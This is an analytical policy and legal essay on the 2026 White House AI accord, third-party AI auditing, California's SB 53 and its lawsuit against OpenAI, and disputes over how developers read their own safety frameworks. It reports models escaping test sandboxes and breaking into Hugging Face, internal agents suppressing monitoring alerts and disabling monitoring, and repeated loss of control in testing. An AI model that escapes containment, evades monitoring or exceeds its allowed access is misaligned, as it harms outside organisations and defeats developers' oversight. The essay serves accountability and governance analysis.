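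The Accord uses "independent" for both a board committee and an outside assessor. For the committee, companies could borrow American stock exchanges' definition of an independent director. The New York exchange, for example, excludes anyone who has recently received more than $120,000 a year from the company apart from director's fees. For the assessor, the Accord has no rules on qualifications, independence, test methods or publication, according to The National Law Review.

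The verbs are weak too. A former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, complained in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could prove the statement false. By this account, the companies use "will" only when agreeing to meet and establish standards. The complaint is fair, but it omits a later sentence in which the signatories call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Anyone suing a signatory would probably quote that promise first.

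### Dates without definitions

The companies that signed the Accord and a government task force are now adding content to it. The companies have agreed to meet regularly on standards and best practices. President Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to consult companies, consumers, public-interest and religious groups and others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Their job is to coordinate policy, a much more limited role than supervising the signatories.

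Members of the force met the companies on 3 December. CNA reported a White House statement in which each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, the companies will announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls on their models, according to the statement as quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the Accord.

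The dates turn parts of a principle into rules. If Meta makes the appointment public, anyone can check on 1 January whether it has named an auditor. But a company could meet every deadline with a weak auditor and an undemanding standard.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward. The auditors are due a month before the standards they might apply, and a board committee could meet to review compliance on the day the standards take effect. An auditor hired in December could help write the January standards and might improve them, but it would then be checking its own work, which American rules on financial auditing prohibit. The task force's 120 days run out on about 1 February, so consumer groups may be using the public consultation to comment on standards that the companies have already adopted.

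It is unclear whether all six companies will share the January standards. The promise to meet regularly suggests that they will, but "minimum internal standards" could mean that each company writes its own. Six separate sets of standards would have the same problem as the Seoul thresholds, which nobody can compare.

A common standard also carries an antitrust risk, because competitors can break the law by agreeing on how to run their businesses. Crowell & Moring warns that the regular meetings may raise this concern, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement to log what AI agents do seems much safer legally than an agreement to delay a model. American law also treats standards bodies more leniently if their procedures are open and balanced, which gives the companies a legal reason to include outsiders.

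In the September Accord, the companies promised that models would not access systems in "unintended" ways, but the December statement uses the word "unexpected". A developer that has seen several models escape from tests would have difficulty calling the next escape unexpected, even if it didn't intend it. The auditor's job also changed from assessing whether controls operate as intended to monitoring "model safety", which sounds broader. These changes may be a press officer's paraphrases, but each auditor will have to put one version or the other in its contract.

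### What an auditor needs to give an opinion

An auditor who gives an opinion vouches that something meets a standard. The auditor therefore needs that standard, evidence, access to the evidence, and enough independence to report bad news.

In American financial auditing, the criterion comes from outside the audited company. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that the US securities regulator recognises, writes the accounting standards. The auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its position fairly, in all material respects, under those standards. "Fairly" is as vague as "robust", but auditors know what to look for from thousands of pages of standards and decades of practice.

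The closest parallel to the Accord is the audit of a company's internal controls over its financial reporting, which Congress required of large listed companies after Enron's collapse. Management must judge its controls against a recognised framework that has been put out for public comment, so a company can't invent its own test. Controls are not effective if they have even one "material weakness", meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go uncaught. The Accord's signatories could adapt this definition, for example by saying that controls are not robust if there is a reasonable possibility that a model could enter an outside system without staff finding out within a day. People would still disagree about what counts as a "reasonable possibility", but the dispute would be about a particular flaw.

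An auditor without a criterion can decline to give an opinion and report only what it found, such as how many alerts staff reviewed and how fast. It can also write its own criterion, take a test from the EU's Code of Practice, or apply the company's own safety framework, which California's SB 53 already requires large developers to follow. An auditor that takes any of these last three options is interpreting the Accord, and its interpretation could spread from client to client, as consultants' systems did in British finance.

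An "evaluator" might interpret the third layer differently again. Evaluators usually test what a model can do, for example whether it can find a way into a protected network. An auditor looks at whether the company's people and software would have noticed it doing so. A company could hire an evaluator and publish impressive test results without getting an outside opinion on its controls. The White House's December statement refers only to an auditor, which may narrow the choice.

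Auditors checking the promise to identify issues "promptly" can't rely on victims to complain. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, and some of the targeted organisations never noticed. The main evidence is therefore the company's own records. If it kept no logs of what its agents did, an auditor may be unable to tell whether there were no break-ins or whether one went undetected. One remedy is for the auditor to have a test agent attempt a forbidden connection and time how long staff take to respond.

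The auditor also needs access to models before release. The incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed involved models in testing, so an auditor who saw only the public product would have missed them all. The auditor also needs records of training and internal use, and interviews with the people who decide whether a warning is serious. Companies have good reasons to restrict this access, because the records may reveal trade secrets or ways to misuse a model. These risks can be managed, as banks and arms manufacturers do by letting auditors in under confidentiality agreements. But the signatories haven't promised auditors any particular access.

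An auditor's independence depends on who can hire, pay and dismiss it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that proved badly misleading. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect audit firms. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but an independent committee of directors hires them. The Accord's fourth layer could work the same way, since the board committee is meant to oversee the outside auditor and receive its reports, but the signatories didn't specify who hires or dismisses the auditor. State law may fill some of the gap. Crowell & Moring reports that California enacted laws in October 2026 creating a process to validate AI auditors, and that Illinois requires safety audits. A signatory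 that hired a validated auditor could better defend the auditor's competence.

None of this helps if the criterion is poor, as happened in American accounting in the 1990s. In 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board proposed that companies deduct from profits the cost of paying executives in stock options, the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Companies lobbied against this, the Senate condemned it by 88 votes to 9, and the board let companies disclose the cost in a footnote instead. It didn't require the deduction until 2004. For about ten years, auditors truthfully certified that accounts met the standard while the reported profits omitted a real cost. Those companies had to lobby an independent body to get the standard they wanted, whereas the Accord's signatories are to write the criterion themselves.

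### Should the companies set the standard?

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves other questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that several layers of audits and reviews should make people more confident that the technology will work as intended.

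Much as with principles, the main argument for self-set standards is that developers know their systems best and can change a standard faster than a legislature can change a rule. Few auditors understand the technology, and a company that chooses its own auditor can also pick one that does.

Commercial interest may also help. Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and once led responsible AI policy at Google, argued in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), a radio interview, that companies want customers to trust their products at a time when polls show deep scepticism about AI. He added that many people inside the companies worry about the risks, partly because they see models that the public hasn't seen. That may well be true, but PYMNTS notes that signatories don't have to publish their audit results, and customers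 can't reward careful companies for audits they can't see.

Opponents see the companies' freedom to set their own standards as the accord's main fault. According to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies may "define what counts as safety", and Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned of "only minimal safeguards". Wheeler's *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) likewise argues that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) proposes backing the voluntary promises with binding enforcement or federal oversight.

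AI Central instead worries that the standard will burden everyone except the companies that signed the Accord. The signatories wrote in the Accord that it may make sense, over time, to turn the four layers into law. They already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so they would comply immediately, while smaller developers and those who publish their models' weights would have to pay to build all of it. This worry is compatible with Paterson's complaint, because a rule can be both weak and expensive for newcomers. A required board committee, for example, costs a small company a good deal but doesn't make any model safer unless the committee acts on what it hears.

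The theory is less convincing as an account of the companies' motives. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for binding rules on all American frontier developers, with outside audits and evaluators permanently based inside the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to the embedded evaluators. The Accord is milder than either proposal, which suggests that the administration's dislike of regulation did more to shape it than any plan to lock out rivals.

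The companies are probably the right people to write a first draft, since outsiders don't yet know enough about how the controls work, but nobody else has a formal role in correcting it. Publishing the January standards in full would let rivals, researchers and state officials point out where they fall short. It would do the companies little harm if the standards left out operational details that could help an attacker.

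### How a voluntary promise can become reasonable care

The Accord has no penalties, but companies can still face legal action over it. Mehta identified the main route as the FTC, which can act against deceptive business practices. If a company breaks a public commitment, the agency can treat the commitment as deceptive. This works only against companies that made the commitment, and it works best when the commitment is specific. The FTC would struggle to prove that controls were not "robust", but if a company published a standard requiring staff to review every alert within 24 hours, the agency could check the logs for compliance. This puts Ferguson in an unusual position, because he heads the FTC and also helps lead the task force pressing the companies for standards.

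The other route is negligence, the part of private law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. A court asks whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken in the same position, and it can do so without a statute defining that care for AI. One of the most persuasive kinds of evidence is what others in the industry do.

This could affect companies that never signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. If a non-signatory's agent broke into a hospital's network and the hospital sued, the hospital's lawyers would show that the developer had no outside auditor. They would then quote the Accord, in which six leading companies call such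 audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" and, as Crowell & Moring points out, make claims about what "every company" is responsible for. Expert witnesses would testify that other developers had hired auditors by the end of 2026, and the jury could conclude that a reasonable developer would have done the same. The hospital would still have to prove that an auditor would probably have prevented the break-in, which may be the hardest part of the case.

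Under American law, a company can follow its industry's usual practice and still be found negligent. In 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no reliable radios, so their captains missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court still held the owners of these two responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote in the 1932 decision, *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides what was reasonable. If the January standards turn out to be weak, a signatory that met all of them could still lose a negligence case.

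A signatory that fell short of its own standard would be in a worse position in court, though it wouldn't automatically lose. American courts often let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety policy, but they generally don't treat the policy as the legal standard, partly because that would penalize companies for promising more than the law requires. Under a separate doctrine, a company that takes on a safety task to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, usually when its carelessness increased the danger or someone relied on the company to do the task.

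Lawyers for the six companies know this, so they have a reason to keep the January standards low or to fill them with words like "appropriate". A precise and demanding standard would help the auditors, but it would also help the FTC and future plaintiffs find violations. Legislators can change that incentive by rewarding companies that adopt a good standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the voluntary one from the US standards agency, NIST. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act includes many of the Accord's ideas, such as strong internal risk management and independent evaluation. A law like Ohio's would encourage precise standards for AI, but it would be dangerous if it protected a standard that the six companies had written alone, because courts could no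 longer find, as Hand did, that a whole industry had lagged behind.

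## Disputes over what a company's own promise requires

A hospital that sued over the White House Accord would have to prove that a developer's carelessness had injured it. Under SB 53, California can sue a developer for breaking its own published promise, even if nobody was harmed. Since January 2026, the law has required each large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

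The legislature left developers to decide most of what their safety frameworks say, so a loose phrase that a company wrote for its own staff can become a legal duty. The law's exemption for good-faith statements covers only what a company tells people about its safety work. A company that honestly misread its own framework might therefore avoid a penalty for claiming that it complied but still be penalized for failing to comply.

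A developer may also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, thinks the law requires very little. He told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that a company only has to choose a safety plan, be honest about it, and change it when necessary instead of violating it. In February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, his group accused OpenAI of failing to do even that.

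### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks with little help. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI gives that rating to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

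OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the rating. After studying past incidents that caused severe harm, OpenAI concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It set a test and a passing score for each skill. Earlier models had failed at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. On simulated networks, for example, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considered passing necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model deserved the rating, but applied it because it could not rule the possibility out.

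A High rating in cybersecurity comes with strong security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers, safeguards against misalignment, and work on better cyberdefence. The dispute was about misalignment, the danger that the model might act against its developer's intentions. The framework requires these safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", when a company's own staff use a model heavily. OpenAI described extensive measures against misuse, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for some users, but it had far fewer against misalignment. It monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which it assesses whether its protections are sufficient.

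The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California law. OpenAI had already responded to this point in the system card, saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the misalignment safeguards for every High cybersecurity model before internal deployment. It said it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

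Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. Gallagher's article presenting the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that two other close readers of safety frameworks, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, agreed.

### The two readings against the text

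The *Preparedness Framework* sets out each capability level in a table, with columns for the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, but OpenAI's reading needs them in the safeguards column. In the risk column, OpenAI explains that a model with both High cybersecurity skills and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy, and its only condition is that the internal deployment must be large-scale.

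This favours the Midas Project, because the drafters wrote conditions into the safeguards column when they wanted them. An appendix on misaligned models also supports its reading. There, OpenAI lists several claims that could show that its protections are sufficient. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, which OpenAI suggests supporting with evaluations of long-range autonomy. If a lack of autonomy cancelled the requirement, OpenAI would have little reason to list it as a way to meet the requirement.

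OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards better. Under the framework, staff first identify the plausible ways a severe harm could happen, then choose safeguards against each one. If misalignment is dangerous only in a model that can act alone for long periods, a model that can't do so doesn't need safeguards against it. The safeguards column is also headed "guidelines", a weaker word than "require", which appears beneath it.

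Another part of the framework supports OpenAI's reading. Under long-range autonomy, it calls for a misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Without an autonomy condition, every model rated High in biology would need a report, but the biology entry in the main table doesn't require one. The provision makes more sense if it applies only to models that already have long-range autonomy.

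*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 text written before anyone had a stake in its interpretation, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI was therefore right that the text left some doubt, but the Midas Project's reading is better because it gives the appendix a purpose.

The main practical difference between the two readings is the burden of proof. The Midas Project reads the commitment as requiring OpenAI to show that a High model lacks autonomy before staff use it on a large scale, while OpenAI reads it as requiring nothing until the model has shown autonomy. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown autonomy, citing "proxy evaluations" and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI concedes in the system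 card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy.

OpenAI applied its standards inconsistently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but for autonomy it treated the lack of a clear demonstration as enough reason not to require misalignment safeguards. If it had applied the more cautious standard to both, it would probably have needed those safeguards even under its own reading of the commitment.

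The evidence about autonomy was mixed. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for a threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction. That is close to automating a complete attack, one of the two routes to a High rating, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that route. According to the system card, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous tasks. However, the security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. In some of Irregular's other tests, it gave up or asked for hints despite instructions to do neither.

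### What a regulator would need in order to choose

A regulator would first have to establish which document was legally binding. OpenAI now designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, but it did not publish it until May 2026. In February, the critics assumed that the *Preparedness Framework* was the binding text. In the reply that Nolan reported, OpenAI defended its reading of that text and did not argue that a different document applied.

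The regulator would then need a rule for interpreting the document. If the author's intention counts, the best evidence would be drafts and messages from before April 2025, when OpenAI issued the current version. They would show whether the drafters had an autonomy condition in mind before OpenAI had a model that benefited from one. If the ordinary reader's understanding counts, OpenAI's intention matters much less. SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks so that outsiders can see how they manage risk, which is a good reason to prefer the ordinary reader's understanding.

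Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and OpenAI wrote the whole framework without negotiating it with anyone. But courts also hesitate to penalise people under unclear rules, because people should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. That concern is weaker when the defendant wrote the unclear rule and could have amended it before the release.

Several facts are also missing. An investigator would need to know how many staff used the model and for what, since OpenAI never specified how much use is "large-scale". They would also need the proxy test results, the scores that OpenAI would have accepted as evidence of autonomy, and the Safety Advisory Group's records, preferably dated, because a finding of low autonomy made before the release would be more convincing than one made after the criticism. The attorney general's office told Nolan that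 it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

### Whether a model had reached "Critical"

A second dispute over OpenAI's higher cybersecurity rating arose in July 2026, when some of the company's models left an isolated test environment during a security evaluation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI identified them as the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. No human directed the attack, which lasted about two and a half days.

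A model reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack strategy against hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI promised that if a model reached this level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

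Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that Johnston thought "a plain reading" made the models Critical. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the criteria. But Johnston also saw room for doubt, because the words "all severity levels" might require a model to find the most serious kinds of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. It was unclear whether the models had done so.

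That doubt affects only the first route. The second has no severity requirement, but it contains three vague terms of its own. The condition about a general goal is easy to satisfy, since the models attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The strategy was probably also "novel", because the models used a newly discovered flaw, and OpenAI's risk column gives attacks of that kind as an example of novel operations.

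The term "hardened" is the most difficult to interpret. OpenAI distinguishes "reasonably hardened" targets, for the High rating, from "hardened" ones, for Critical, and defines neither. To apply the test, someone would have to examine the defences of both Hugging Face and the test environment. If the environment was badly built, escaping from it is weaker evidence of the model's ability. Worse precautions by OpenAI therefore make it easier for the company to argue that the model was not Critical.

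OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. Two weeks later, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The post did not explain how OpenAI had weighed the break-in or name the unreleased model that took part.

The incident also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had argued that the misalignment safeguards applied to a High model with long-range autonomy, and these models had operated by themselves for days. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment". The framework doesn't define that phrase, although it counts significant agents that work only inside the company as deployments. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments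 and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored all the other work in which models used tools.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. By December, both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, were rated Critical, and the UK AI Security Institute said that its own tests supported the rating.

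It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It paused Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. But some Astra training continued under the strictest controls. If those controls amounted to a standard for Critical models, OpenAI no longer had to halt. The framework doesn't specify what such a standard must contain, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions on safeguards, subject to the board.

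In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the update only after it had evidence that a model might have reached that level. The company therefore had to interpret "halt" when it had the strongest incentive to read the word narrowly.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Its caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53.

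The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state generally has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't have to prove intent. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

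Bonta also argues more generally that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state's evidence includes OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. That is more times than OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

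The other claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's view that unsafe testing could do more damage to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society. The state can win this claim by showing that the conduct was unreasonable, without proving that OpenAI broke a published promise.

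California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, the state would need to prove 200 violations to match the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. That may not be difficult, because California courts have often counted violations by the number of people a company misled.

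SB 53 would have been hard to apply to these events. Its duty to report a loss of control applies only if the incident kills or injures someone. Its rules on misleading statements concern catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's framework, while the state objects to OpenAI's broader assurances about testing. The attorney general would also have needed a clear promise to enforce. By July OpenAI had designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the law, and the most relevant line is probably its statement that the company runs its models in sandboxes, with restricted outgoing connections "by default". OpenAI could reply that it had done so and that the models had broken out.

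The state could in principle still argue that a breach of SB 53 was an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, without bringing a separate claim under SB 53. The court would then have to interpret OpenAI's framework.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Pusateri said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. Bonta's office disagreed, telling the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

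OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported models that broke into outside systems. But it doesn't answer the claim of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true. Evidence that the whole industry has this problem might even hurt the company by suggesting that it knew enough to make more careful promises.

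### What a judgment could settle

If the court finds that OpenAI misled the public, it will have to say what an ordinary person would understand by phrases such as "constant oversight". It could decide, for example, that a company may not use such phrases when it monitors only some of its tests. Other developers would have good reason to check their own claims, because many describe their monitoring in similar terms.

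An order to change OpenAI's practices could be even more informative, because the judge would probably have to spell out what "adequate" safeguards are for that company. An order to "use adequate safeguards" would be too vague for a court to enforce, since the company has to know what would put it in contempt. The judge might instead require certain tests to run without any internet connection, or staff to respond to an alert within a fixed time.

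The judgment probably wouldn't settle either dispute about the *Preparedness Framework*. The court can decide that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly without deciding whether they were Critical, or whether a High model without long-range autonomy requires misalignment safeguards. It would reach these questions only if the state argued that the framework itself was a deceptive statement, or based an Unfair Competition Law claim on SB 53. Even then, the court might rule only on whether the public was likely to misunderstand the framework, not on what a regulator should take it to require.

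Any interpretation would also have limited reach. A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other California courts, so a binding interpretation would have to come from an appeal. Even that wouldn't bind the EU's AI Office, which is questioning OpenAI separately. The case might also settle first, as disputes between companies and attorneys general often do. A settlement usually contains detailed duties but no admission and no ruling on what the law means. Competitors would still read its terms closely as a guide to what the attorney general considers enough.

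### Clearer wording or smaller promises

A company that could face enforcement over a vague promise can protect itself by replacing it with a clear one that it knows it can keep, or by no longer making the promise. OpenAI has done both to some extent.

In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI reuses its High and Critical definitions for cybersecurity as Tiers 2 and 3 and adds examples that make them easier to apply. The Tier 3 examples include autonomously discovering and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities, directing a campaign without help, and sustaining a complete operation without human intervention. The case for the top rating in the Hugging Face attack is stronger under these examples than under the older text. The document also has provisional tiers for loss of control, which cover how autonomous a model is and how well it evades monitoring. In February, OpenAI had no thresholds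 for long-range autonomy.

The new document is much vaguer than before about what happens when a model reaches a tier. It doesn't tie particular safeguards to each cybersecurity tier, and it omits the promise to halt development at Critical. It also omits the requirement of misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, which removes the ambiguity behind the February dispute from OpenAI's legal document. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" mitigations that bring the risk down to acceptable levels. It also says that it may approve a model for continued development and internal use where the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that it would otherwise withhold approval.

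In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The thinner text may also have an innocent explanation, since the new document is a public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's Code of Practice, and the confidential version may contain more. But SB 53 makes a company answerable for the framework it publishes, so Californians can't hold OpenAI to commitments that appear only in the confidential version.

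Anthropic had made a similar choice earlier. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached. The Midas Project is a critic of these companies, but its account fits what OpenAI did a few months later.

SB 53's penalties probably don't explain Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause commitment, because that commitment was in its voluntary policy. Anthropic cited slow governments and competitors who would not stop. Gallagher quotes a further reason from Holden Karnofsky, who said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced the company to slow down. Karnofsky didn't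 think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a legal penalty would add to this kind of pressure, since a company that must halt at Critical has a reason to rate its model High instead.

Precise wording doesn't remove that pressure. In August 2025, xAI adopted one of the clearest limits in the industry, promising not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Nobody could dispute the number, so the disagreement was about which models the limit covered. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit.

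Google and the Midas Project had such a dispute in February 2026. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". That month Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models, and the new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first replied that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had run more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. An increase of more than 50 percentage points seems material in any ordinary sense of the word, but only Google knew which model its customers were using.

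OpenAI became much more specific after the Hugging Face attack. In August it announced that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An auditor could use the logs to check whether OpenAI followed these rules. On 16 September OpenAI also published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. But OpenAI made these changes after a public failure, and in documents other than the one it had designated under SB 53.

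A company can't fully protect itself by moving its promises out of the safety framework that the law requires. The Unfair Competition Law also covers blog posts and voluntary policies, so OpenAI could face a claim over a misleading promise in any of these documents. But if the state wins, company lawyers may advise publishing fewer specific assurances of any kind. Companies would still have to publish safety frameworks under SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, and the EU's Code of Practice places comparable duties on its signatories, as Gallagher notes. However, SB 53 allows a framework to contain little detail.

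Gallagher points out that SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion, and argues that the law needs minimum standards, independent checks and some barrier to weakening commitments. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, defends SB 53's open-ended approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best practices.

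Ball is probably right about technical methods, but a legislature doesn't need to know the best method to require every framework to specify what the company will do at each capability level. It could also require a company to publish its reading of an unclear provision before relying on that reading to release a model. Under the second rule, OpenAI could still have adopted its "in conjunction with" interpretation, but it would have had to defend it while the Midas Project and the attorney general had time to object.

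## What regulators cannot see and how they try to find out

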